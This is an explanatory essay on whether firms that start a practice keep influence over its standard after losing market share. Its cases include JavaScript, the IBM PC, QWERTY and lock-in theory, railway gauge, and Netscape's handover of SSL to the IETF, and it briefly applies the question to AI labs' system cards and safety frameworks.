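# Do firms that set early norms keep influence over standards after losing market share?

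## What does it mean for a firm to keep influence over a standard?

Web browsers run programs in JavaScript, which Brendan Eich designed in May 1995 at Netscape Communications, then the leader of the browser market. It has become one of the world's most widely used programming languages, and Wirfs-Brock and Eich report in *JavaScript* (2020) that 71.5% of professional developers used it in a 2018 survey. Netscape has no say in the language today. A committee of Ecma International, a standards organisation in Switzerland, decides what each new version contains, and Netscape's owner, America Online, announced in July 2003 that it was disbanding the company.

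Other firms have also introduced a practice while leading a market, seen rivals copy it, and then lost the lead. Much of the research on standards concerns "standards wars", in which two incompatible technologies compete for the same buyers, as VHS and Betamax did in home video. What a former leader still has once the market has adopted its practice is a separate question, and the answer depends on how influence is defined.

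### Practices, standards and standards bodies

A firm's market share is its portion of the sales or users in a market. A practice is anything a firm regularly does or builds that others could copy, such as a file format, a plug, a programming language or a yearly report. An early norm-setter is a firm that introduces a practice while it leads its market, and whose rivals then copy the practice.

A de facto standard is a practice that most of a market follows without any formal decision to adopt it. Egyedi, in *The Impact of Competing Committee Standards*, contrasts de facto standards with committee standards, which are negotiated agreements. In her account, a company's specification becomes a point of reference for other firms because the products that embody it have a sizeable market share. Once rivals have copied the practice, their products embody it too, so the original firm can lose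 most of its customers to them without reducing the number of people who use the standard.

Some practices have to match for products to work together. A browser that could not run JavaScript would fail on a large part of the web. A conduct norm, by contrast, is a rule about how a company behaves, and products can work together without it. If a company drops a promise to publish the results of safety tests, its products will work as before.

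A standards body is an organisation in which firms and experts agree on and revise written standards. Baron and Spulber put the number of active standards bodies at about one thousand. Three come up repeatedly in the history of the internet and the web.

- The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), founded in 1986, writes the protocols that carry data across the internet. The IETF has no members. Anyone may join a working group's mailing list, people take part as individuals even when an employer pays them to, and groups decide by "rough consensus" without voting.
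- Ecma International, which publishes the JavaScript standard, is an association made up mainly of companies. Under Ecma International's *Ecma By-laws* (2025), each ordinary member, the class of company with full rights, has one vote in the General Assembly. Ecma International's *Ecma Rules* (2024) also give each member one vote in a technical committee, and a new work item needs the support of at least three members.
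- The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which Tim Berners-Lee founded in 1994, writes standards for web pages. It has more than 330 member organisations and takes decisions by consensus, according to W3C's *Who we are*.

A handover is the transfer of a practice from the firm that made it to a standards body, a foundation or a government. Under its principle of "protocol ownership", the IETF accepts responsibility for all aspects of a protocol it takes over, and does not try to control protocols for which it is not responsible. A company that hands a protocol to the IETF therefore gives up the right to decide alone, and its remaining influence depends on what its engineers can persuade others to accept.

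None of these bodies officially weighs opinions by market share, but it is less clear whether share matters in practice. Fiedler, Larrain and Prufer (2023) call the evidence mixed. They cite a 1990 study by Weiss and Sirbu, which found that committees tended to favour technologies backed by large firms that contributed heavily. Cargill (2011), in *Why Standardization Efforts Fail*, draws on the same study but concludes that sponsors succeed when they submit written technical contributions and understand the market. If size is what matters, a declining firm's influence in the committee should shrink along with its sales, whereas if written contributions matter, the firm can keep its influence for as long as it can pay people to write drafts.

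### Three forms of influence

A firm can keep influence over a practice in any of three senses. The practice can survive, meaning it is still in use, whoever now maintains it. The firm can control revisions, meaning it decides what the next version contains. Or the firm can keep recognition, meaning its name or credit stays attached to the practice.

An invented example shows how a firm's practice and recognition can outlast its control over revisions. Suppose that a parcel company called Harrow leads its market and starts printing a square code in the corner of every label, with the destination, weight and date in a fixed order. Other carriers copy the layout so that their sorting machines can read Harrow's parcels too. Fifteen years later, Harrow carries one parcel in twenty. Every carrier still prints the square code, so the practice has survived. A committee of carriers now decides the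 layout, and last year it removed the weight over Harrow's objections, so Harrow does not control revisions. Warehouse staff still call the code "a Harrow", so the firm keeps its recognition.

Had a few details been different, Harrow's engineers might still write the committee's drafts, but the code would go by a neutral name that no customer connects with the company. Or the carriers might all have switched to radio tags, and the square code would survive only in histories of logistics that credit Harrow. A firm can be recognized for a practice that has died out but cannot have much control over it, because the power to revise something nobody uses has little effect.

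Real cases are less tidy, especially when it comes to recognition. Netscape never owned the name JavaScript. Sun Microsystems registered the trademark and licensed it to Netscape, and Oracle owned it as of 2020. The written standard avoids the word and uses "ECMAScript" instead. By contrast, according to Communications of the ACM's *The IBM PC*, people still described rival manufacturers' personal computers as "IBM Compatible" when IBM's own machines were less compatible than those of its competitors.

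Survival is also a matter of degree. After thirty years of revision, a practice may have little in common with the original, and a firm's successors may keep one part and drop the rest. Asking which parts are still in use is usually more informative than asking whether the practice survived.

### Five questions for each case

The same five questions can be put to a programming language, a computer design or a company policy:

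1. How large was the firm's lead? Rivals have more reason to copy a firm with most of the market than one that is slightly ahead.
2. When did it lose the lead? The date shows whether a handover came from a leader with other options or from a firm already in trouble.
3. What survived? This may be the whole practice, one component, or only the name.
4. Who controlled revisions afterwards? The candidates include a standards body, a rival, the original firm, and nobody in particular.
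5. By what route did the practice pass on? A firm may arrange a handover, or rivals may simply copy. Codification, the writing of a voluntary practice into law or regulation, is another route, and so is the movement of staff from one organisation to the next.

The answers to the first two questions depend on market share figures, which vary with what one counts (units sold, revenue, or people using the product) and how one defines the market. The answer to the third does not explain why a practice survived. One common explanation is lock-in, in which each user would lose more by leaving a practice than they would gain from a better alternative.

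A firm may also refuse to hand its practice over to a standards body. Sun submitted its Java language to two standards bodies in turn, one of them Ecma, and withdrew it both times over the terms. It then set up the Java Community Process, in which competitors could help to develop specifications while Sun kept an absolute veto. Cargill argues that the failed efforts still served Sun, because they gave Java about three years to build up a following while competitors held back. He repeats claims that Java code grew from 5 million to over 500 million lines in that time, but warns that the numbers are suspect. The attempt at standardisation failed, but Sun kept control of revisions, which it would have lost in a handover.

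### The selection problem

JavaScript and the IBM PC are famous because they lasted. Anyone who traces today's standards back to the firms that made them will find only standards that survived, and may conclude that standards tend to outlast their creators' market lead.

Studying only the practices that survived can greatly overstate how often a firm's practices outlast its lead. Suppose leading firms launch 100 practices, rivals copy 20, and 5 of those 20 are still in use after the firms lose their leads. A historian who studies only those 5 finds a survival rate of 100%, but the rate is 25% among copied practices and 5% among all attempts. The remedy is to count the failed attempts as well, starting with those of the same firms.

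Some of the standards Netscape backed did not catch on. In August 1996 it proposed *JavaScript-Based Style Sheets* (Montulli, Eich and colleagues, 1996), which used JavaScript to set the fonts and colours of web pages. Eich, who had designed JavaScript a year earlier, co-wrote the proposal. Netscape built the system into version 4 of its browser, but the web settled on Cascading Style Sheets (CSS), which the W3C recommended in December 1996 and which Microsoft had already begun to support. Lie and Bos (1999) welcome this outcome in *The CSS saga*, though they designed CSS and so are not neutral. Netscape also co-sponsored a standard for reusable JavaScript components, which Ecma approved in 1999 as ECMA-290. Wirfs-Brock and Eich found no record that anyone implemented it, and Ecma withdrew it in 2009.

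In 1987, IBM replaced its personal computers with the PS/2, a new range whose heavily patented internal design it expected rivals to license. Rivals copied the smaller disk drives and the new keyboard and mouse connectors, but not the overall architecture.

Netscape still led the browser market when it proposed its style sheets, and IBM led in personal computers when it launched the PS/2. Rivals turned these proposals down at the outset, apart from a few PS/2 parts, so a lead was evidently not enough to make them follow. These failures are evidence about how often a leader's proposal becomes a norm, but weak evidence about how long a norm lasts once rivals have adopted it. Better evidence would come from practices that a whole market copied and later dropped, which are harder to find because few people write their histories. One example is the disk controller in IBM's PC/AT of 1984. It set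 a de facto standard, and other firms worked hard to make compatible drives, yet by the end of the 1980s the makers of compatible PCs were moving to a cheaper and faster design.

Cargill argues that whether a standard has failed depends on whose goals one counts. He lists six ways a standard can fail, from never getting started to being ignored by the market once it is finished. In one of the six, the market accepts the standard and its owners then use it to manage that market, for instance by charging royalties on patents. The owners would count that as a success. For a question about a firm's influence, the relevant goals include the firm's own.

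### Losing share and leaving the standards body

A former leader can lose influence because customers leave it or because it stops sending people to the body that revises the standard. The two often happen close together, because a shrinking firm cuts the staff who attend meetings, and histories tend to describe them as a single decline.

Netscape kept a formal role in the JavaScript standards committee after losing market share, but the role did not bring results. Its share of the browser market had fallen below 14% by June 2000, yet its delegate, Waldemar Horwat, remained editor of the planned fourth edition of the standard for another three years. He resigned in the week in July 2003 when America Online disbanded Netscape and laid him off, and the committee never finished the draft. Microsoft's presence in the committee, meanwhile, declined as its market share grew. Its employee Herman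 Venter attended his last meeting in June 2002, by which time Microsoft had won the browser market.

A company can also lose a market and stay in standards work for decades. IBM had lost first place in personal computers by 1994. Ecma International's *Organisation* page lists an IBM representative as Ecma's vice-president and as chair of its Executive Committee, and Netscape does not appear among the company members. These positions give IBM no control over PC design, but they show that a firm with other businesses to pay for its delegates can keep taking part, which Netscape could not do once its owner had closed it. When a firm's influence ends, it is worth checking whether the firm lost the argument or stopped attending.

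### What AI labs publish

AI labs, the companies that develop large AI models, publish several documents that raise the same issue. A system card reports a model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a provider's models. A safety framework describes how a company assesses severe risks from its models and decides which safeguards they need. A few labs introduced these documents and others copied them, as rivals once copied Netscape and IBM. But all three are conduct norms, and an AI model runs just as well without a system card, so a lab that overtakes the originators can rewrite or drop the format without breaking anyone's product.

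## Why might a practice outlive the lead of the firm that started it?

The most studied reason a practice outlives its originator's lead is that too much already relies on it for anyone to abandon it. A practice can also last because the originator keeps its engineers on the committee that revises it, or because a government makes it compulsory. Other organisations may also copy it, sometimes because they hire people who learned it elsewhere. The originator's control over the practice differs greatly among these four cases.

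### Installed base

The installed base of a practice is the products, documents and habits already built around it. The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled its effect in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and then in the 1989 article that made the argument famous, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

In Arthur's model, people arrive one at a time to choose between two technologies, A and B, and each keeps what they choose. Half prefer A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. A person's payoff from a technology is a fixed value that reflects their own taste, plus a bonus for every earlier user of that technology.

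Take someone who prefers B. Let b be the fixed value they put on B, a the lower fixed value they put on A, and s the bonus per earlier user. If n_A people have already chosen A and n_B have chosen B, this person will go against their own taste and choose A when

a + s × n_A > b + s × n_B

Subtracting a and s × n_B from both sides and dividing by s gives the lock-in threshold, which *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* derives in the same way:

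n_A − n_B > (b − a) / s

In *Path Dependence*, Puffert adapts a set of payoffs from Arthur. A person who prefers B values it at 10 and A at 8, and each earlier user of an option adds 0.1 to its value. The market locks in to A once A leads by more than 2 / 0.1 = 20 users, because even people who prefer B then choose A. The table shows the choice for someone who prefers B.

| Earlier users of A | Earlier users of B | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Choice |
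|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 | B |
| 40 | 30 | 12 | 13 | B |
| 50 | 30 | 13 | 13 | Either |
| 80 | 55 | 16 | 15.5 | A |

Once A is 21 users ahead, everyone chooses it, whatever their taste, and its lead grows with each arrival. Until one technology reaches that threshold, the lead moves up or down by one at random, like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin. The standard mathematics of such games gives an average of 441 choices to reach the threshold. A technology that got there at the 441st choice would have 231 users against 210, or only 52% of the market. One that was ten users ahead at some earlier point would have had about a three in four chance of winning.

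In the formula, n_A is the number of people who use technology A, whoever sold it to them. Suppose A has 80 users, all supplied by the firm that introduced it, and B has 55. If rivals copy A and win over 70 of A's users, the originator keeps only 10, but A still leads B by 25 and the market stays locked in. Copying can even strengthen the lock-in, because each new customer a rival signs up for A adds to n_A. The formula therefore explains how a practice can survive its originator's decline, but it does not imply that the originator keeps any influence over how A develops or gets credit for it.

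The bonus can come from compatibility, as when trains can run onto a neighbour's track. It can also come from learning, since, as Arthur pointed out, engineers improve a technology as they gain experience with it. Learning can favour a practice even when compatibility doesn't matter. Puffert describes research by Cowan, who traced the dominant "light-water" design for nuclear reactors to power plants for submarines. Governments rushed the design into civilian use during the Cold War to show that nuclear technology had peaceful uses, and the experience engineers then gained made it the sensible choice for later reactors.

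An installed base does not always protect a practice. Arthur's model assumes that anyone can adopt either technology, and he noted that it does not fit patented or secret techniques, because their owners can set a price. IBM's PS/2 was heavily patented, rivals mostly declined to copy it, and it never built up the wider base that the older PC had. Arthur also found that two technologies can share a market indefinitely if the bonus from wider adoption eventually stops growing. Changed circumstances can also dislodge an established practice. Farmers who control pests with predatory insects need their neighbours to do the same, because pesticide drifts between fields and kills the predators. This locks whole districts into one method or the other, but according to Puffert new pests and resistance to pesticides have sometimes broken the lock.

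A determined owner of the alternative is a more common threat. In another of Arthur's examples, everyone has the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 0.1 with each additional user, while B starts at 4 but gains 0.3. Every newcomer chooses A, which is worth 19 after 90 users, whereas B would have been worth 31 if they had all chosen it. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the theory's best-known critics, replied in 1995 that an owner of B could foresee this and pay people to start. With these numbers, the owner would need to give discounts totaling 63 units to the first 20 users, since the 21st would find B as good as A. The owner could recover that money later through higher prices. Puffert accepts the logic but argues that in most historical cases nobody knew in time which technology would turn out better.

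A firm that comes first may also fail to pass the threshold. Sony's Betamax video recorder came out before VHS but lost to it. Sony had no major partners, while JVC gave up part of the recorder market by sharing VHS with several large competitors, who quickly built factories for it. Early VHS tapes, unlike Betamax tapes, were also long enough to record an American football game.

### The keyboard dispute

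The QWERTY typewriter keyboard is the example that made lock-in famous. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged an alphabetical keyboard by trial and error to stop the type bars jamming. The arms maker E. Remington and Sons took over manufacturing in 1873, and its mechanics finished the design. This gave QWERTY only a small lead. David estimates that the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s, and typewriter production reached only 1,200 machines in 1881.

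Rivals soon sold machines that had no type bars to jam. Some used a layout better suited to English, with a middle row of ten letters that can spell more than 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without type bars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

David attributes the persistence of the Remington layout to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which teachers taught on that layout from the start. Touch typing created three conditions that together hold a standard in place. A typewriter was worth more to an office if trained typists knew its keys, which David calls technical interrelatedness. The more typists learned a layout, the cheaper it became to run an office around it, which is an economy of scale. Typists also could not easily unlearn a layout, so their investment in it was close to irreversible. Manufacturers could change their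 keys more and more cheaply, so it made financial sense for them to adapt the machines to the typists.

The industry called the layout "the Universal", so Remington did not get recognition for it. The layout stayed in place because thousands of typists had memorized it, so no maker controlled its revisions afterwards.

David also argued that the market had settled on the wrong standard. His evidence was the keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. US Navy experiments in the 1940s had suggested that its extra speed would repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior, and they made the same case for general readers in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996).

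Liebowitz and Margolis mainly criticized the Navy study, which retrained 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards. After 83 hours, their average speed had risen from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Another 18 typists had further training on QWERTY and improved by 28%, from 29 words a minute. But the experimenters compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, while for the QWERTY group they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the averaging at the start alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. They also found that Dvorak, who held the patent on the keyboard, was the Navy's top expert on such studies at the time.

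A later test favored QWERTY instead. In January 1956 the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, announced a trial of the Dvorak layout, and a few months later the government decided to stay with QWERTY (Library of Congress 2023). In the experiment, run by Earle Strong of Pennsylvania State University, ten government typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to match their old speed on the new keyboard. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of equal skill, who improved faster. The experiment was small, but it compared the options an employer would face, retraining typists on Dvorak or giving them more training on QWERTY.

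Puffert concludes that David and his critics are each partly right. The claim that retraining typists would cost more than it gained appears to hold. QWERTY is probably somewhat worse than the alternatives, by 2 to 6% in the studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite and by about 10% in the estimate of the design expert Donald Norman. But the critics never answered David's account of how QWERTY won. They showed that typists on other layouts also won speed contests, and argued that rival makers could have trained typists themselves, but offered no evidence that those makers did so in the years when QWERTY was winning.

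Others have since joined the critics. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested in 2009 whether people in a laboratory market would stay with an inferior product, and found no cases in which they did. Galbraith and Kay (2025) argue that QWERTY was an efficient design and that its success was no accident.

Whether a rival keyboard is 2% or 10% faster matters little to the question of a practice's survival, since both sides accept that the makers converged on one layout and that switching would not be worthwhile. The difference does affect how much the case shows about lock-in. If QWERTY was about as good as any alternative, people may have kept it because it worked. Few users rearranged the keys even after computers made it easy, which could mean that typists are reluctant to relearn or that they have little to gain.

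Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is a clearer example. The standard gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches comes from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle in northern England and is now used on more than half of the world's routes, although most engineers have favoured a broader one. Track and wheels wear out at different times, so each replacement has to fit what is already there. The gauge has lasted without any influence from the mines where it began. Spain, whose gauge differs from that of France, has put off converting because it would cost an estimated 5 billion dollars. Puffert finds no significant part of the world where the gauge is now independent of its early history.

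### Seats in a standards body

A firm that wants a say in the next version of a practice it started needs people in the group that decides on it. Some firms hand their practice to a standards body partly for this reason, as Netscape did with SSL, its protocol for encrypting web traffic. It is unsettled whether a firm's influence in such a body depends on its sales or on the work it contributes. Two statistical studies, one of firms and one of individual engineers, bear on this question.

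Leiponen (2008), in *Competing Through Cooperation*, tracked firms over time in the Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which writes standards for mobile networks. Firms that took part in technical consortia outside 3GPP contributed significantly more to its new specifications. Leiponen also found that once a firm had become central to the technical committees, it could further influence the outcome through change requests, which are proposals to amend a specification. Making change requests comes close to controlling revisions in the strict sense, and in these results it is associated with participation. However, participation costs money, and a firm with healthy sales can afford to join more consortia than a declining one.

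Patents also give firms influence over a standard. The developers of the third-generation mobile standard declared around 16,000 patents essential to it. A firm that owns one of them can collect royalties from phone makers long after its own phones have stopped selling.

Simcoe and Waguespack (2009), in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, studied individual engineers at the IETF, which announces each new draft by email. Between 2000 and 2003, when submissions piled up before meetings, staff often replaced some authors' names in the announcement with "et al.", though the draft's front page still listed everyone. This let the researchers compare drafts whose well-known authors were named in the announcement with drafts whose well-known authors were hidden. They counted authors as high-status if they had ever chaired an IETF working group, a role rather like that of a journal editor. Drafts submitted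 in the rush might have been worse, so the researchers subtracted the effect of hiding less prominent authors' names.

The study covered 3,719 drafts that individuals had submitted on their own initiative and 1,326 that working groups had in effect commissioned. Among individual drafts with no chair among the authors and no names hidden from the announcement, 5.5% reached publication. Naming a chair in the announcement raised the chance by 10 percentage points, and hiding the name removed 6.6 of those points. The name alone accounted for about two-thirds of the advantage. *Status, Quality, and Attention*, the version published in 2011, puts the share at up to three-quarters. The estimate rests on only 127 drafts with a hidden chair. When the researchers accounted for how many documents each author had already published through the IETF, this record explained the effect and the chair's title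 added nothing.

A well-known name seems to help by attracting attention. The IETF was receiving about 80 new or revised documents a week, averaging 23 pages each, and participants discussed drafts on more mailing lists when they could see a chair's name. Hiding names made no difference for drafts that working groups had commissioned, 47% of which were published. Only these drafts can become formal IETF standards, so a well-known name helps a new idea get discussed but has little effect on what a standard finally contains.

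The researchers measured attributes of individual people, who can take them to another employer, and did not measure market share. A shrinking company that keeps two or three respected engineers may still get its ideas read. If it lays them off, a rival may benefit from their reputation.

In a 2012 article on standard-setting committees, Simcoe also linked a slowdown in the IETF's output between 1993 and 2003 to the internet's rapid commercialisation, which gave participants more to fight over. Economists often model such committees as wars of attrition, in which each side holds out until another gives way. A firm that has lost its customers can still delay a revision it dislikes, because a body that works by consensus must answer its objections. But delaying a standard gives a firm less influence than writing it, and a firm that is losing money will find it harder to hold out.

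This route ends when the firm stops sending people, as Netscape did, and it fails if the market ignores the committee.

### Imitation and people

Companies adopt one another's codes of ethics and copy the layout of one another's annual reports, which technical dependence cannot explain. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that three pressures make organisations in the same field resemble each other. Coercive pressure comes from governments and from organisations on which others depend. Mimetic pressure arises under uncertainty, when managers who do not know what works copy organisations that look successful or legitimate. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members have similar training and move between employers.

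On this account, a firm's lead matters most at the beginning, when others are deciding whom to copy. Once most of the field has adopted a practice, newcomers copy the field and need not know who started it. In 1983, the sociologists Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker found a pattern of this kind in the spread of civil service rules among American cities between 1880 and 1935. A city's characteristics predicted whether it adopted the rules early on, but predicted adoption less well over time. Tolbert and Zucker inferred that later cities adopted the rules because a proper city was expected to have them. The figures would look similar if the rules had become cheaper and better known, so they support the theory but don't prove it.

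People also carry practices from one project to another. The standard railway gauge spread because George Stephenson, who had used it on the coal tramways near Newcastle, chose it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. Engineers in Britain, continental Europe and North America took that line as their model. Stephenson's rivals for the contract had proposed a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches, and Puffert argues that the world's railways might look quite different if they had won. People call the standard the Stephenson gauge, so the credit has gone to him rather than to the mines that used it first.

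Typists' skills helped keep QWERTY in use. David points out that few employers had a reason to pay for training on a better keyboard, since the typist could take the skill to another office. For the same reason, the layout did not depend on any single employer. A practice that workers learn and take with them survives one firm's decline as long as other firms are hiring.

Copying does not preserve a practice reliably, however. Managers who imitate success will turn to a new model when the market leader changes, and switching is easy when products do not have to be compatible. They may also copy the visible part of a practice and leave out the part that made it succeed. The Navy keyboard study is a small academic example. Economists cited its result for years, but when Liebowitz and Margolis looked for the report, the Navy Library, the Library of Congress and the National Archives could not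 produce it. They eventually got a copy from Dvorak International, and suspected that many of those who cited the study had only read one another.

### Codification in law

A law can keep a practice going after firms no longer want to copy it, because they face a penalty for dropping it no matter which firm leads the market. Tolbert and Zucker found that civil service rules spread quickly through cities in states that required them and slowly elsewhere.

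When a standard is written into law, legislators and regulators gain control over revisions, to an extent that depends on the law's wording. If the law names a dated version, that version remains the legal requirement until someone amends the law. If it refers to whatever version a standards body currently publishes, that body can change the legal requirement, and any firm with influence there also has influence over the law. Lawmakers have turned both web accessibility guidelines and AI safety frameworks into legal duties.

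Regulation can strongly protect an old practice, as it did with British coal wagons. In 1915 the economist Thorstein Veblen mocked the "silly little bobtailed carriages" in which British railways still hauled coal. Collieries owned many of these wagons, an arrangement that had suited both them and the railways in the mid-nineteenth century. Regulation required the railways to carry even antiquated wagons at set rates or pay high compensation.

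Scott, whose research Puffert summarises, estimates that larger wagons under railway ownership would have cut operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24%. The small wagons nonetheless lasted until the state nationalised both industries after the Second World War. Another historian, Van Vleck, defends them as a way to deliver small loads just in time, but Scott found that few customers benefited from small loads. No regulation prescribed the size of a wagon, but the rules raised the cost of replacing one enough to keep the small wagons in use.

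The case also shows how this route ends, since a change in the law removed within a few years a practice that had lasted in the market for decades. Governments may also decline to codify a practice, as the US government did with the Dvorak keyboard after testing it. They may fail to enforce the laws they pass, and a national law binds only firms within its reach. The firm that started the practice may also find the legal version a burden, because it must meet requirements that others wrote.

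### Rules that outlast a dominant power

Scholars of international relations have argued for decades over whether international rules outlast the dominance of the state that led in creating them. After 1945 the United States led in setting up the rules for world trade, money and oil. According to hegemonic stability theory, which drew on the work of the economist Charles Kindleberger, an open world economy needs one dominant state to maintain it, so the rules should decay as that state declines.

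The political scientist Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that governments keep to shared rules because the rules are useful to them. The rules help governments learn what others are doing, make each new agreement easier to negotiate, and damage a government's reputation on other issues if it cheats on one. Such rules are hard to create, and a dominant state may have to do much of the work. Maintaining them is easier, so governments may keep rules that they could no longer agree on from scratch.

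If this argument holds for companies, rivals will keep using a former leader's practice when it saves them trouble, and will value it most where trust is scarce. For example, a common format for reporting safety tests lets customers and regulators compare firms, and a firm that drops it invites suspicion. This can keep a conduct norm stable even where compatibility doesn't matter, but only if someone notices the breach and cares.

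In a 1988 critique of Keohane, Joseph Grieco argued that governments care about whether others gain more than they do, so they may abandon rules that benefit everyone. A new market leader could likewise drop a practice that helps its competitors more than itself. John Mearsheimer, another critic, argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power among states. On that view, rules can outlast the state that wrote them, but the strongest states will rewrite them to suit themselves. A practice could therefore survive, as Keohane's argument suggests, while new market leaders change it to suit themselves, as Mearsheimer's suggests.

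In 1987 Susan Strange argued that the United States had not lost its dominance, because it still shaped the structures of finance, security and knowledge within which other states acted. If she was right, the survival of American rules does not show that rules can outlast the dominance of the state that set them. The same problem arises with companies. Netscape's remaining strength cannot explain JavaScript's later success, because the company had closed, but some of IBM's later influence may rest on power it never lost.

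## What happened to SSL after Netscape lost the browser market?

SSL (Secure Sockets Layer) encrypts the traffic between a web browser and a website, so that anyone who taps the connection cannot read a card number or alter a page. Netscape introduced it in 1995. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) renamed it Transport Layer Security (TLS) and has published every version since 1999, by which time Netscape had lost its lead in browsers.

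### Why Netscape made it

In 1994 Netscape was giving away its browser and hoped to sell web servers to shops, whose customers had to feel safe sending card numbers over the internet. *TLS*, a set of Columbia University lecture slides, describes the company's options. Encrypting at a lower level of the network would have required changes to operating systems, whose makers had no reason to help an unknown start-up. Digitally signed purchases would have given shops evidence to show a judge, but the banks had no system for processing them. The remaining option was to encrypt inside the browser and the server, both of which Netscape wrote. The slides describe this as the worst solution architecturally and say its only advantage was that it was doable.

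An SSL connection begins with a handshake, in which the browser lists the encryption methods it supports and the server picks one and returns its certificate. The certificate is a file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a particular encryption key belongs to that site. The browser checks the authority's signature against a list of trusted authorities its maker built in. The two sides then agree on secret keys and send all further data in encrypted packages called records, each with a code that reveals tampering.

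Netscape never published SSL 1.0. The developer of BearSSL, a free encryption library, writes that the company apparently showed it once to outside researchers, who broke it immediately. Kipp Hickman designed and built the first released version, SSL 2.0, in three months, according to Feisty Duck's *The Legend of Kipp Hickman*, and it shipped with Navigator 1.1 in March 1995.

### Netscape's fall from 80% to 3%

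The best early figures on Netscape's Navigator browser come from the US antitrust case against Microsoft. In findings of fact from 1999, which the US Department of Justice (2006) keeps online, the judge put Navigator's share of browser use above 80% in January 1996, at 55% in November 1997 and at about 50% by late summer 1998. Microsoft's Internet Explorer rose from about 5% to about 50% over the same period. Microsoft's economist relied on surveys that showed Navigator steady at 55 or 56% for most of 1997, but the judge gave them no weight because many respondents had misunderstood the questions.

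Bekker (2002) reported later counts by the web analytics firm WebSideStory, which put Netscape's share at 32% in 1999, 13% in August 2001 and 3.4% in August 2002, when Internet Explorer had 96%. These counts used a different method from the earlier figures, so the size of the drop between 1998 and 1999 is uncertain.

The judge accepted that Internet Explorer had improved, but found that it would have gained far less market share, and far more slowly, without Microsoft's other measures, such as limits on how PC makers could feature Navigator. Internet Explorer also supported SSL, so people who switched browsers kept using Netscape's protocol.

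### The agreement with Microsoft

Netscape offered SSL to the IETF well before its share began to fall. On 14 March 1995, Jeff Treuhaft of Netscape wrote to Vinton Cerf, who had helped design the internet's basic protocols, that Netscape would submit SSL to the IETF's standards process, attach no royalties or restrictions to the resulting standard, and support it in its own products. Cerf (1995) forwarded the letter to the IETF's leaders in *Re: SSL Protocol and the IETF* and warned Netscape that the standard might not look at all like SSL or keep its name. In April, Elgamal and Hickman (1995) filed the specification, *The SSL Protocol*, as an IETF draft, which later expired.

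Microsoft then derived a rival protocol, PCT, from SSL 2.0, according to a 2014 recollection, preserved on dotat.at, by Tim Dierks, who wrote the reference implementation of SSL 3.0 under contract to Netscape. Only Microsoft's own browser and server supported PCT. Netscape also wanted to fix SSL 2.0 but would not let Microsoft take over the standard, so it wrote SSL 3.0, a much larger revision. Others in the industry wanted to avoid a split. Dierks's employer, Consensus Development, hosted a meeting, with Barbara Fox representing Microsoft, at which Microsoft and Netscape agreed to support the IETF in taking over the protocol.

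In March 1996 Taher Elgamal, Netscape's chief scientist, posted a draft charter for an IETF working group to a mailing list. *Charter for TLS (Transport Layer Security) WG* (Elgamal, 1996) included both SSL and PCT among the group's starting points. In April Microsoft circulated a proposal called STLP, which Stephens (1996), a Microsoft program manager, described as an experiment in merging the two protocols, with SSL as the base. Elgamal (1996) replied that STLP contained nothing from PCT, and that Microsoft's changes either risked security holes or had nothing to do with the task.

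The two sides also disagreed about how open the design of SSL 3.0 had been. Yee (1996), a computer scientist who had spent time at Microsoft, thought Netscape had chosen the protocol's features almost alone. Elgamal answered that about 12 companies had sent comments. According to Karlton (1996), one of Netscape's designers, Microsoft had the specification by November 1995 but sent no comments until it produced a complete rewrite.

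On 29 May 1996, 27 people met in Palo Alto. Murray (1996), in *Re: 5/29 TLS Meeting Notes*, counted nine from Netscape and three from Microsoft, and found the meeting "somewhat contentious" but surprisingly productive. The minutes that Stephens sent out show that the group asked two cryptographers, Paul Kocher and Bruce Schneier, to write a discussion document based on SSL 3.0. Treese (1996), in *Transport Layer Security Working Group Meeting at the 36th IETF*, recorded that the working group adopted SSL 3.0 as its starting point on 24 June.

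This was probably the meeting Dierks remembered, since Fox, Schneier, Kocher and Dierks all attended. But Netscape had made its offer 14 months earlier and the working group was already forming, so the firms had mostly settled whether the IETF should have the protocol. It was still undecided whose text the IETF would start from, and Netscape's was chosen.

Netscape did lose the SSL name. The four candidates Murray listed were SSL 3.1, STLP, TLS, and PK1, for the shared initials of Paul Kocher and Phil Karlton. People argued largely along company lines. Only those who worked for neither Netscape nor Microsoft wanted TLS, but each firm would accept it to avoid the other's choice.

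### Were the changes only for show?

Dierks also recalled that the group had to change SSL 3.0 itself, so that the IETF would not seem to be "rubberstamping" Netscape's protocol. At the time, Dierks (1996), in *Modifications to the SSL protocol for TLS*, gave technical reasons for the changes:

- SSL 3.0 computed its tamper-detection code with an outdated version of a method called HMAC, and TLS would use the current one.
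- The code did not cover the version number in each record, so TLS would include it.
- Some encryption methods need filler bytes, or padding, to complete a block of data. SSL 3.0 did not specify their value, so a careless program might send leftover contents of its memory.
- The specification was unclear about when a server should ask for the browser's certificate, and existing products did it at two different points.

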